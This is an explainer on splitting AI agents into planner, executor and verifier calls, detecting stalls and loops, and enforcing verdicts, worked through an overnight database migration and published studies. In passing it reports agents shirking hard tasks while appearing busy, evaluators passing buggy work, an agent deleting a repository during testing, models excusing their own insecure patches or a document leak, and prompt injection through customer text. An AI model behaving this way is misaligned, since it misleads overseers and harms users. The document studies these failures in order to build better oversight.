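# Separate planner and verifier calls in AI agents, stuck-loop detection and escalation to a person

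## Agents, plans and checks

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database query or a file edit, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Some agents make every decision in that one loop, while others split the work. One model call, the *planner*, turns the task into an ordered list of steps. An *executor*, which is one or more other model calls, carries out the steps with tools. A *verifier*, which can be another model call or an ordinary program, checks the plan, a step or the result. The split gives engineers a chance to stop a bad plan before it does damage, and the verifier's reports can show them that an agent has stopped making progress.

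Suppose an agent must move a web shop's order table, which has 120,000 rows, to a new database overnight without losing any orders. Customers keep ordering while the copy runs, and no engineer is watching. In its guide to long-running goals for its coding agent Codex, OpenAI recommends deciding before such a job what the agent should achieve, what it must leave alone, how it should validate its progress and when it should stop. For the shop, the new table must hold every order, the agent must not change the old table, row counts and order totals must match, and the agent must stop by six in the morning whether or not it has finished.

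### One turn of the loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its standard form, in which each turn has a thought, an action and an observation. In the order-table job, the model's first thought might be that it needs to know the old table's columns. It then writes a query to list them as its action, and the program runs the query and returns the list as the observation. The model's next thought might be that the new database does not accept the old date format, and its next action might be to try a conversion on ten rows.

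The *context* is all the text available to a model call. In this example, it consists of the shop's instructions plus every thought, query and result so far. Yao and colleagues write the context at step t as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The model picks its next action based only on this context. They enlarged the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. A thought is an action from L. It changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It is only added to the context, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought). If the model writes that it has copied 40,000 rows when it has copied 35,000, the wrong number becomes part of the context for every later call.

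Current products run much the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex appends each tool result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, which may be an answer or a question. Every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can handle in one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when the history grows too long.

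*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) lists four jobs that a single model does in a loop like this: choosing the strategy, choosing each action, putting the action into the right format, and judging whether the result is good enough. In the shop's case, the model that decided to copy in batches and wrote the copy commands also decides that the copy is complete.

That last job is why such a loop may have no way to decline a task. In the question-answering version of ReAct, the model had three actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. None of these was for reporting that it couldn't answer. Yao and colleagues capped the number of steps at seven or five, depending on the test, and passed the question to a different method if the model hadn't answered by then. An agent like Codex can at least write a message admitting failure, but only if the model itself concludes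 that it has failed, because nothing outside the loop can make that judgment.

Afoud and Wu ran a small pilot of what happens then. They gave five questions, each needing four linked lookups, to a model with 8 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. They tried a plain ReAct loop and a loop with a planner, for ten runs in all, and every run reached the 12-step limit without using the finish action or giving an answer. With the limit removed, ten more runs called the same tool repeatedly until the provider cut them off. A version with program checks around the loop and no planner answered in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two, but those runs were the same five questions run twice with identical results. This version also had a rule against re-running a repeated action, which Afoud and Wu concede might explain the difference by itself. In their exploratory runs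 on larger models, the unchecked loops did stop and answer, but some of the fluent answers to harder questions were wrong. The pilot is decent evidence that a weak model may never stop, but not much evidence about strong models.

Builders can give an agent a way to stop when it can't reach its goal. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a page of documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a command that has a second, smaller model read the conversation after each turn and judge whether the goal is not yet met, met, or impossible. A verdict of "impossible" ends the run with a reason. If the new database had too little disk space for the order table and the agent had no permission to add more, the shop's engineers could find that reason in the morning instead of a log of failed copies.

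### Writing the plan first

With a planner, the first output is a list. For the shop it could read:

1. Back up the old table.
2. Create the new table with matching columns.
3. Copy the rows in 24 batches of 5,000.
4. Pause new orders, then copy any that arrived or changed during step 3.
5. Compare row counts and order totals in the two tables.
6. Point the shop at the new database and reopen ordering.

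Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe an executor that receives one step at a time. It can be a cheaper model, a ReAct loop confined to that step, or plain code. Step 3 above hardly needs a model. The expensive planning model may run only once, and the plan is written down before any rows are moved, so a person or a program can check it and reject it. A fixed plan also gives some protection against hostile text. An agent that reads delivery notes in mid-loop may follow instructions that a customer has typed there for an AI. An executor with a settled list of steps cannot add a new one, though the text can still corrupt the data that one step passes to the next.

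Planning in advance makes an agent less flexible. A ReAct agent can respond to a surprise on the next turn, while a wrong step in a plan stays wrong unless the system has a way to rewrite it. Planning can also make results worse. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, adding a planner to the checked version cut its score from eight out of ten to one. The four subtasks shared a limit of 12 steps, which left three each, and one wrong intermediate answer spoiled everything after it. The pilot used short lookup questions and a weak model, but both problems could affect bigger jobs too.

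An agent can also have a plan without having a separate planner. Bolin shows that Codex gives its model a tool for updating a task plan. The tool makes the plan visible, but the model that writes it is the one already running the loop, with the same context.

### What a check is, and when to run it

A verifier written as ordinary program logic is a *gate*, such as a script that fails the shop's run unless the two tables have equal row counts. A verifier that is a model call is a *judge*. The shop could use one to read the six steps and assess whether they would preserve orders placed during the night. Gates take almost no compute and give the same verdict every time, but they catch only the errors their rule covers. The row-count script, for example, would pass two tables with different prices if their row counts matched.

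Either kind can make two types of error. A *false acceptance* is passing something bad, such as a plan without step 4, which would lose the night's new orders. A *false rejection* is turning down something good, such as the six-step plan, for lacking a backup that step 1 already makes. False rejections lose time, and the shop's night is short enough for that to matter.

A bad plan is easiest to fix if a check catches it before execution, when revising it takes another model call or two. In *ATLAS* (2025), a travel-planning system, a checker compares each proposed plan with a list of constraints and returns "valid" or "invalid" with feedback, which the planner uses to revise the plan. In coding tools, the user often checks the plan. Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini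 CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a similar read-only mode in Google's coding agent.

A check at this stage can't detect what only execution will reveal, such as a malformed date in row 70,001. *Waypoint* (2026) deals with this by requiring the plan file to label each assumption with its basis: evidence already observed, a named outside source, a gate that will run later, or nothing. A reviewer of the shop's plan could then see that "all dates convert cleanly" is a guess.

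Checks after each step catch such surprises while they are still small. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a verifier runs after every tool call. It assesses whether the result is valid and whether the agent now has enough to answer, then returns a single yes or no. The run ends on a yes or when it reaches its turn limit. The shop's equivalent is a row count after each batch, which reveals a failure in batch 7 before batch 8 starts.

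Step checks can miss errors in how the steps fit together, as one of Afoud and Wu's failed runs shows. The task was to find the son of a navigator who had explored the coast of a certain continent. Step 2 of the plan returned the wrong person. Step 3 treated that person as a region and returned James Cook as the explorer of its east coast. Every step passed its own check because its answer was non-empty, of the requested type and present in a retrieved paragraph.

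This is why a final check compares the whole result with the original task. Step 5 does this for the shop. It comes before the switch because the old table is still live then and the agent can back out.

### Slow agents and stalled agents

A *stall* is a period in a run when the agent keeps acting but gets no closer to finishing. A *loop*, in this narrower sense, is a stall in which the agent repeats an action or cycle of actions. If the agent resubmits batch 7 every two minutes and gets the same date error each time, it is in a loop. If it tries one date library after another and batch 7 still isn't in the new table, it has stalled without looping.

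A slow agent, unlike a stuck one, is still getting closer to finishing. An agent that has copied 13 of 24 batches by four o'clock may miss the deadline, but each batch leaves less to do. Only a measure of remaining work can distinguish the two cases, since both can run for a long time and show plenty of activity. Some designs therefore keep a progress ledger, a running record of whether the task is advancing. According to Anthropic's documentation, a long Claude Code run started from a script "can look stuck" because it prints nothing until the end. When background work has held up a goal for 30 minutes, Claude Code lists the running tasks and prompts the model to read their output, wait for any that are progressing, and fix or stop any that are stuck.

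Agents can stall without repeating themselves, and the stall can look like diligent work. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the software company Cursor first ran many coding agents as equals on one project. The agents avoided the hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

### From ReAct to separate roles

In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, ReAct's best prompt completed 71% of tasks, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced the gains to the close resemblance between the prompt's worked examples and the test tasks, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action. The ReAct loop remained in use, and Afoud and Wu describe most deployed agent frameworks as ReAct with a list of tools attached.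 Yao and colleagues had also noticed its characteristic fault, which is that the model gets stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) separated judging from the acting call. An Actor attempted the task, an Evaluator scored the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model wrote notes on what had gone wrong, which the Actor read on its next try. Over 12 rounds of attempts, this completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. The Evaluator in that result was a hand-written rule that triggered reflection if the same action brought the same response for more than three cycles, or if the agent took more than 30 actions. The first condition detects loops, but the second doesn't distinguish slow progress from no progress. It would interrupt a healthy order-table run, which needs 48 actions just to copy and count 24 batches. Reflexion also reset the game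 between attempts, which isn't possible in a shop with live orders.

In the same month, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model draft, criticise and revise its own output for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks but barely moved in mathematics (from 92.9% to 93.1% for GPT-4). ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics exceeded five points. The model could often repair an error but seldom found one unaided, which is one reason to put the check in a separate call.

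By 2025, the roles had standard names. Del Rosario and colleagues list a planner, an executor, a verifier that checks the plan before execution, and a refiner that fixes the problems the verifier flags. Li and colleagues built a planner, executor, verifier and answer-writer from one 7-billion-parameter model and reported accuracy gains of 4 to 15% over the best rival systems. They also trained the planner inside the running system, so the reported gains do not show how much splitting the roles helped.

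After the trouble that Lin describes, Cursor split its agents into planners that create tasks and workers that complete them. A judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of these agents worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. In March 2026 Anthropic described a planner, a generator and an evaluator that build whole applications. The generator and evaluator agreed on what "done" meant before each stage of work, and the evaluator then tested the running program and failed the stage if any score fell below a threshold. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, was released during the project, the engineer dropped the stages and moved the evaluator to a single pass at the end. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built less without it. The evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead" on tasks that the new model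 already handled reliably alone.

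## How to connect a planner and a verifier

The simplest arrangement is two model calls with an ordinary program between them. This program, which engineers call a *controller* or coordinator, sends the job to the planner and passes the plan to the verifier. If the verifier accepts the plan, the controller starts the executor, which neither model can do by itself. If not, the controller returns the objections to the planner and requests another plan. The engineer has to decide what text goes into each call, what form the answers take and when the controller stops retrying.

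### What the planner receives and returns

The planner needs the task, its constraints and a list of the executor's tools. For the order table, that means the shop's requirements, the columns of the old table, and the commands for querying, copying and switching databases. The planner seldom needs tools of its own. Del Rosario and colleagues would at most let it list the executor's tools, on the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires.

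The planner also needs a way to reply that it can't plan yet. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes HEART, a system whose planner first judges whether it has enough information. If it doesn't, it asks the user a question instead of writing a plan. Somebody has to be in the office to answer, so for an overnight job the shop should plan in the afternoon and execute at night.

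The plan should be data that a program can read. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable format in its system, VeriMAP. Each step has an identifier, a name, an instruction, named inputs, named outputs and at least one test of completion. A separate list records each step's dependencies. These may not form a cycle, so the controller can always put every step after the ones it needs. Fixed names for inputs and outputs prevent a common failure, in which one step returns `rows_copied` and the next looks for `copied_count`.

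How much detail belongs in the plan depends on what information the planner has in advance. The engineer who built Anthropic's application-building system told the planner to specify deliverables and leave the technical details to the executor, because a wrong detail in the plan would cause errors in everything built on it. In a database migration, for example, the plan has to include the order of the operations, but the executor can choose how to convert dates after it has read some of them.

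Suppose the planner's first attempt at the order-table job is this:

| Step | Action | Depends on | Done when |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Create the new table | none | Its columns match the old table's |
| s2 | Switch the shop to the new table | s1 | The next order lands in the new table |
| s3 | Copy the 120,000 rows | s1 | The copy command ends without an error |
| s4 | Compare row counts | s3 | The counts are equal |

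Gates can check the form of a plan before any judge reads it. Afoud and Wu list nine that suit any plan. Six check that the plan parses, has an acceptable length, repeats no step, has a proper final step, gives each step a completion condition of a recognised type and names only tools that exist. The other three reject a step that refers to itself, a later step or a step that doesn't exist. The plan above would pass all nine.

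It would also seriously disrupt the shop that night, because step s2 sends customers to an empty table. If the copy then fails, the shop is already running on that table. The final count can miss the failure. If 300 old orders fail to copy while customers place 300 new ones, both tables hold 120,000 rows and s4 passes. The test for s3 is also weak, because a command can skip rows and still end without an error. A completion test should describe the state of the tables rather than the behaviour of the command.

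### What the verifier sees

The verifier should get the task, the rules, the plan and any facts needed to judge it, such as the table's columns, but not the conversation that produced the plan. Similarly, the judge in Afoud and Wu's design reads the item under review and the specification it must meet, but never a transcript. A call set up this way has a *fresh context*. It costs less because its input is shorter, and it avoids the risk that a model judges a plan too leniently after reading the argument for it.

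The evidence on how much to withhold from the verifier is mixed. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a separate critic model review the finished work of seven coding models. One version of the critic saw the task and the file changes, and another also saw the full record of the agent's work. When the critic worked from the task's requirements, seeing the full record improved accuracy more on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks (9.5 points against 6.9), but less on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs (3.9 against 6.6). Human raters comparing visual work also preferred the results of the critic that saw less.

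Each coding test had only about 30 tasks, so a three-point gap is weak evidence in either direction. Giving the critic the full record reliably raised its cost by 29 to 43%, and Zhang and colleagues recommend giving it the task and the changes by default. They tested reviews of completed work, and the nearest equivalent for reviewing a plan is to give the critic the task and the plan.

An engineer can also withhold too much from the verifier. *Veritas* (2026) describes a customer-service test in which an airline passenger buys a basic economy ticket and asks to use all her free baggage allowance. The model that wrote the check couldn't see the airline policy that governs the booking. One version of the check required zero bags and rejected the officially correct booking. In another version, the model guessed one bag, which happened to be right. The shop's verifier would have the same problem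 without the rule that orders placed during the copy count as orders. It needs every rule it has to enforce, in the same words the planner received.

The verifier should be able to read the database but not change it. Zhang and colleagues let their critic run its own checks but not modify the work. Two of their failed runs show the danger of unrestricted testing. In both, a coding agent was checking its own website deployment. One agent deleted a repository to prepare for another test and lost a script that the deployment needed. The other left test content on the live branches. Similarly, a verifier with write access to the shop's database could leave a fake order in it.

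### The verdict and the revised plan

The controller needs the verifier to return a value from a short fixed list, with the reasons in separate fields. It can't act on free text such as "the plan is mostly sound, but here are a few improvements." VeriMAP's model-based checks, for example, return a score of 0 or 1 and a sentence or two of reasoning.

Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a page of documentation for its hosted agents, has a richer format. A grader in a separate context scores the work against a list of criteria, each concrete enough to check by itself. The grader returns an explanation of which criteria passed, and there are five possible results: the work is satisfactory, it needs revision, the agent ran out of attempts, the user interrupted, or the grader returned "failed", which means the criteria don't fit the task, for example because they contradict it. The "failed" result is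 worth copying because some instructions can't be satisfied. If the shop's instructions forbade any pause in ordering and also forbade any order from arriving during the final copy, no plan could satisfy both, and a controller that kept asking for revisions would waste the evening.

For the shop's first plan, the verifier might return:

```json
{
  "plan": 1,
  "verdict": "revise",
  "checks": [
    {
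      "rule": "The new table holds every order",
      "result": "fail",
      "steps": ["s2", "s3", "s4"],
      "reason": "s2 moves customers to an empty table before
                 s3 fills it and s4 compares it.",
      "required_change": "Make the switch depend on the copy
                          and the comparison."
    },
    {
      "rule": "Row counts and order totals match",
      "result": "fail",
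      "steps": ["s4"],
      "reason": "s4 ignores totals, and orders placed after
                 s2 distort the count.",
      "required_change": "Pause ordering, copy the latest
                          orders, then compare both."
    },
    {
      "rule": "The old table does not change",
      "result": "pass"
    }
  ]
}
```

The required-change field makes the verifier specify a change that a revision could make. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a judge without this requirement rejected every plan it read because the plan didn't guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan can do. The plan number is also needed, so that accepting plan 2 doesn't authorise plan 3.

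The planner's second attempt is the six-step plan from the previous section, now with dependencies and tests:

| Step | Action | Depends on | Done when |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Back up the old table | none | The backup restores with the same row count |
| s2 | Create the new table | none | Its columns match the old table's |
| s3 | Copy the rows in 24 batches | s1, s2 | The new table holds all 5,000 rows of each batch |
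| s4 | Pause new orders and copy any that arrived or changed during s3 | s3 | No order is missing from the new table or differs there |
| s5 | Compare row counts and order totals | s4 | Both match |
| s6 | Switch the shop to the new database and reopen ordering | s3, s4, s5 | The shop reads and writes orders in the new table |

The controller should send the whole revised plan back to the verifier, including the parts it did not flag, because a revision can create new problems. In this case, if s5 fails, ordering now stays paused until somebody wakes up. The verifier returns the plan for one more change, the planner adds an instruction to reopen ordering on the old table if s5 fails, and the third plan passes.

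### Enforcing the verdict and limiting revisions

The controller should enforce the verdict in ordinary code. If the verdict only goes back to the planner as advice, the planner can ignore it. Afoud and Wu's definition of verification requires that the verdict come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and that the controller enforce the verdict.

The strongest way to enforce a verdict is through permissions. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tools for its current step, so that an agent doing a calculation cannot send an email. In the shop's case, the controller would hold the credentials for the switch and release them only after recording a pass for s5 under the accepted plan. An executor that wrongly concluded the copy was complete still couldn't move the customers.

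Three attempts is a common limit. *Define outcomes* sets a default of three rounds and a maximum of 20. Jin and colleagues tested different limits in HEART, a system whose planner writes a new plan when a step fails its check. On ToolBench, which tests the use of real web services, HEART passed 47.6% of tasks with no replanning, 51.4% with one new plan allowed, 65.9% with two and 75.1% with three. Allowing five added only 0.2 points. HEART ran on an 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger planner might need fewer attempts.

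Zhang and colleagues also found that gains shrank when they repeated reviews of finished code. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench was 62.7% after one round, 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four. Neither experiment measured revisions to a plan before execution, but both suggest that most of the benefit comes in the early rounds. When the shop's planner runs out of attempts, the controller should stop without changing the database and record the last objection.

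A system usually has other limits besides this one, and they multiply. VeriMAP allows three attempts at each step and five plans in all, so a six-step job could take 5 × 6 × 3 = 90 step attempts, each of which may use up to 20 model turns. In VeriMAP's published pseudocode, a failed plan sends the program back to a point before the line that sets the plan counter to zero, so the limit of five would never take effect unless builders who copy the code move that line.

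VeriMAP also starts each new plan from the beginning. That does little harm in a maths problem, but in the shop it would mean trying to create a table that already exists and copying rows that are already there. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends inspecting the current state whenever the effect of an earlier operation is uncertain, and matching the repair to the fault. A malformed date in one batch calls for a local fix and another check of that batch. If the new database lacks space, the planner has to revise the plan, and the verifier has to recheck every step that assumed there was enough.

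### When the planner writes the checks

The planner writes the completion tests in the shop's plan, and VeriMAP takes this idea furthest. Its planner writes several checks for each step, some as short Python programs and some as plain-language criteria for a judge. The executor is a cheaper model that receives its own step and the outputs it needs, but not the overall task. After each attempt, the verifier runs every check for that step, and the step fails if any check fails. The executor then receives the error message for its next attempt. After three failed attempts, the planner receives the failed plan with a record of what went wrong, and writes a new plan.

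Xu and colleagues reason that the planner is best placed to specify what each step must deliver to later steps, because it is the only component that sees the whole job. A verifier that only applies a given test needs less understanding of the job.

In one VeriMAP example, the task was to find a value of x that does not solve (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 for any value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and the executor offered both as answers. A general-purpose judge accepted both. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that put each candidate back into the original equation. At x = −2 everything cancels and the equation holds for every a, so the check failed. The executor read the error and gave the correct answer, 2, on its next attempt.

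In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and the smaller GPT-4o mini executed them. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 working alone in a ReAct loop, with a planner and no verifier, and with a planner plus a judge that had only the step's instruction to go on:

| System | BigCodeBench-Hard (74 programming tasks) | Olympiads (500 competition maths problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 36.49% | 40.8% |
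| Planner, no verifier | 28.38% | 21.4% |
| Planner and general judge | 28.38% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP | 40.54% | 41.2% |

The lead over GPT-4.1 alone is small, at three programming tasks and two maths problems. Xu and colleagues also report a 9.8-point gain on Olympiads, from 58.6% for o3 alone to 68.4% for VeriMAP, but in a separate run with o3, a stronger reasoning model, as the planner. Using o3 as the planner left the programming score at 40.54%, one task ahead of o3 alone. All these models are old by late 2026.

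The comparison with the general judge is more informative, since both systems used the same models for planning and execution. On the programming tasks, the general judge accepted a wrong program in 71.62% of tasks, which was every task its system failed. VeriMAP did so in 22.97%. Because the general judge almost never rejected anything, letting it trigger new plans did not raise its system's score, while new plans raised VeriMAP's score by more than nine points.

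VeriMAP's stricter checks also rejected correct programs in 21.62% of tasks, whereas the general judge rejected none. The checks helped much less with maths. Of all VeriMAP's Olympiads answers, 58.8% were wrong and 55.4% were wrong but accepted, so the checks missed nearly all the errors that remained. A program is easy to test by running it, but most competition answers have no equivalent test.

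A planner that writes the tests can build its misunderstanding into them. In the shop's faulty first plan, the test for the switch checks that the next order lands in the new table. That test would pass even with 120,000 orders still missing. VeriMAP has no separate review of the plan before execution. The planner's tests are useful for checking steps, but something other than the planner has to review the whole plan.

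### Agreeing on "done" before the work starts

In Anthropic's March 2026 system, the model doing the work and the model checking it agree on how the work will be tested. The planner first expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The *generator*, which is the executor, then builds one feature at a time in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify the result. The *evaluator* reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a contract. In a project to build an app for making video games, the contract for the level editor had 27 criteria.

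The contract is needed because the specification is deliberately vague. The evaluator can't test a line such as "users can edit levels", and if the generator alone decides what the line means, it can choose a meaning that its work already satisfies. In the shop example, the executor could take "copied" to mean that the copy command has finished, while the verifier could take it to mean that the rows are in the new table. They can agree on the meaning beforehand in one exchange of messages.

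After each sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running application, inspected its database, and scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. At first, it found real bugs but classed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested little beyond the obvious paths. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions to address them. The evaluator continued to miss bugs in deeply nested features, but he still found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

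The engineer compared the full system with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a game maker. Both ran Claude Opus 4.5, and the full system cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's application looked reasonable, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, although a character overlapped a platform after landing on it and one wall was too high to jump.

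This was one pair of runs, and the engineer judged both. The planner had also turned the sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, so part of the extra money paid for a larger product. The comparison can't separate the evaluator's contribution from the planner's. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports broader tests of the separate grader in its commercial product, in which task success rose by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. That figure is the best case from the company's own tests, and it combines the effects of written criteria, a separate grader and repeated attempts.

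The engineer then tried to make the system cheaper. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse without showing which parts had mattered, so he removed them one at a time. The resulting slimmer version, for Claude Opus 4.6, kept the planner and the evaluator but dropped the sprints. He tested it by having it build music-production software, which took about four hours and $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

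He thinks every part of such a system rests on an assumption about what the model can't do, and that each new model is a reason to retest those assumptions.

### Why one component must own the verdict

As a system gains planners, executors and checkers, each can more easily leave the overall result to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured this in teams of Claude models. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the task described as fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had chosen the numbers so that no program could do both. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, who each built one module.

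With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models and five points or less for two weaker ones.

Neither adding reviewers nor giving coders extra safety instructions consistently closed the gap. The researchers tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. In each version, a coder couldn't finish without approval. They repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In other versions, they told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, or told the coders to refer any concern to the manager. The most effective approach was to name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the assembled program and permission to edit any file,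 and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the assembled program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across five models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The safety specification seems to have worked differently. It made agents' decisions more cautious but hardly affected how often they tested the program.

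This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers observed the three behaviours and did not assign them. It also fits their second programming task less well, in which teams built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The gaps in that task ran from 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours explained only about 16% of the single agent's advantage. The safety lead alone made almost no difference on average, but the lead and the specification together recovered about two-thirds of the gap. All the teams used Claude models.

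Some of the failed versions already had a single owner. When the manager reviewed all the work, it held every approval, but it checked one module at a time and couldn't edit files. The safety lead, by contrast, had to answer for the assembled program and could act on what it found. To own the result, a verifier seems to need both the duty to test all of it and the power to act on a failure.

In the order-table job, the decision to switch to the new database needs an owner. The shop's goals can conflict, as the sepsis goals did. At ten to six, with a few hundred orders still uncopied, the deadline is a reason to switch, but the rule against losing orders forbids it. One judge may have approved the copy script, another may have approved the date conversion, and the executor may have reported that its batches are complete. All three reports can be correct while orders are missing. The controller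 should therefore run the s5 comparison itself on the two complete tables and treat every other report only as information. If the comparison fails, the controller withholds the credentials and reopens ordering on the old table.

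## Does a fresh call judge a plan better than the call that wrote it?

The simplest way to check a plan is to ask the planner. After the planner writes the steps for the order-table job, the controller can add a message to the same conversation to check whether those steps would lose any orders. The model already has the task and the table's columns in its context, and the provider can often reuse its earlier processing of that text. The controller can also request the plan and a verdict in one reply. A fresh context takes more work because the controller has to collect everything the verifier needs and send it again.

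That work is worthwhile only if a model judges its own plan better from a fresh context. A fair test keeps the model and the item under review the same and changes only where the item appears. Most such tests have used code, documents and maths answers, so the results may not fully apply to plans.

### The same patch in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, a model wrote a patch (a change to a program's code) for a real software bug and rated how correct the patch was, out of 10. The researchers used three formats:

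- In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and the rating in one reply.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the baseline format, the patch appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation, with no sign of who had written it.

Each bug came with tests that showed whether the patch really worked. Khullar and colleagues could therefore measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. Their measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half:

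AUROC = P(r_working > r_broken) + ½ P(r_working = r_broken)

For patches by GPT-5, the baseline ratings scored 0.99, the same-turn ratings 0.89 and the previous-turn ratings 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch, the model would rank about 1 pair wrongly from a fresh context, 11 in the same turn and 8 a turn later.

Khullar and colleagues call the cause *self-attribution bias*, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so the bias mainly produces false acceptances. In another task, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve its insecure patch when the patch appeared in its own turn. In a simulated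 office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Every model showed the bias on some tasks but not on all. The prompts were simple and the conversations short. A planner that has spent an hour querying the shop's database has a much longer history, and the study doesn't show whether that makes the bias stronger or weaker.

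### Why position matters more than a label

Khullar and colleagues also showed each model the same insecure patches in new conversations, labelled as its own work, as another model's work, or not at all. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10 across these conditions. They didn't test the labels inside the planner's own conversation, so it remains unclear whether a disclaimer would help there.

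A label only adds a claim to the user's message, and the model still reads the patch as text to assess. The layout of a conversation has a different effect. Hidden markers separate the model's turns from the user's, and Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier output acts as a commitment that distorts its later judgment. This distortion also seems specific to text the model actually wrote. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on GPT-5's patches stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Claude's turn. On essays they had not written, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essay appeared as their own.

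The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated how harmful some code was, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This is probably because the extra reasoning starts from the same conversation, which already contains the commitment. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, perhaps because more text separated the action from the rating. For the shop, telling the planner to think harder about its own plan is not a reliable substitute for a new call.

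### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, and the model replied. In the other, the wrong answer was the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as:

blind spot = 1 − (A_own / A_user)

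Here A_own is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own turn, and A_user is the share after the same error in the user's turn. A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on tasks from trivial arithmetic to multi-step mathematics. The models could often have fixed their own errors but didn't. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average.

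Tsui also found part of the mechanism in two small models. Tsui recorded each model's internal activity at the end of an error, once with the error in the user's turn and once with it in the model's turn, and averaged the difference. Subtracting this difference while the model processed its own error made it correct the error more often, while a random change of the same size generally didn't. This is further evidence that position affects how a model processes a text, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the order of the turns.

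The 64.5% figure would be a poor estimate for a modern planner. Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, which Tsui attributes to training on examples full of mistakes and corrections. The models also were not asked to look for errors in their own turns, whereas a controller that requests a verdict gives a prompt similar to "Wait".

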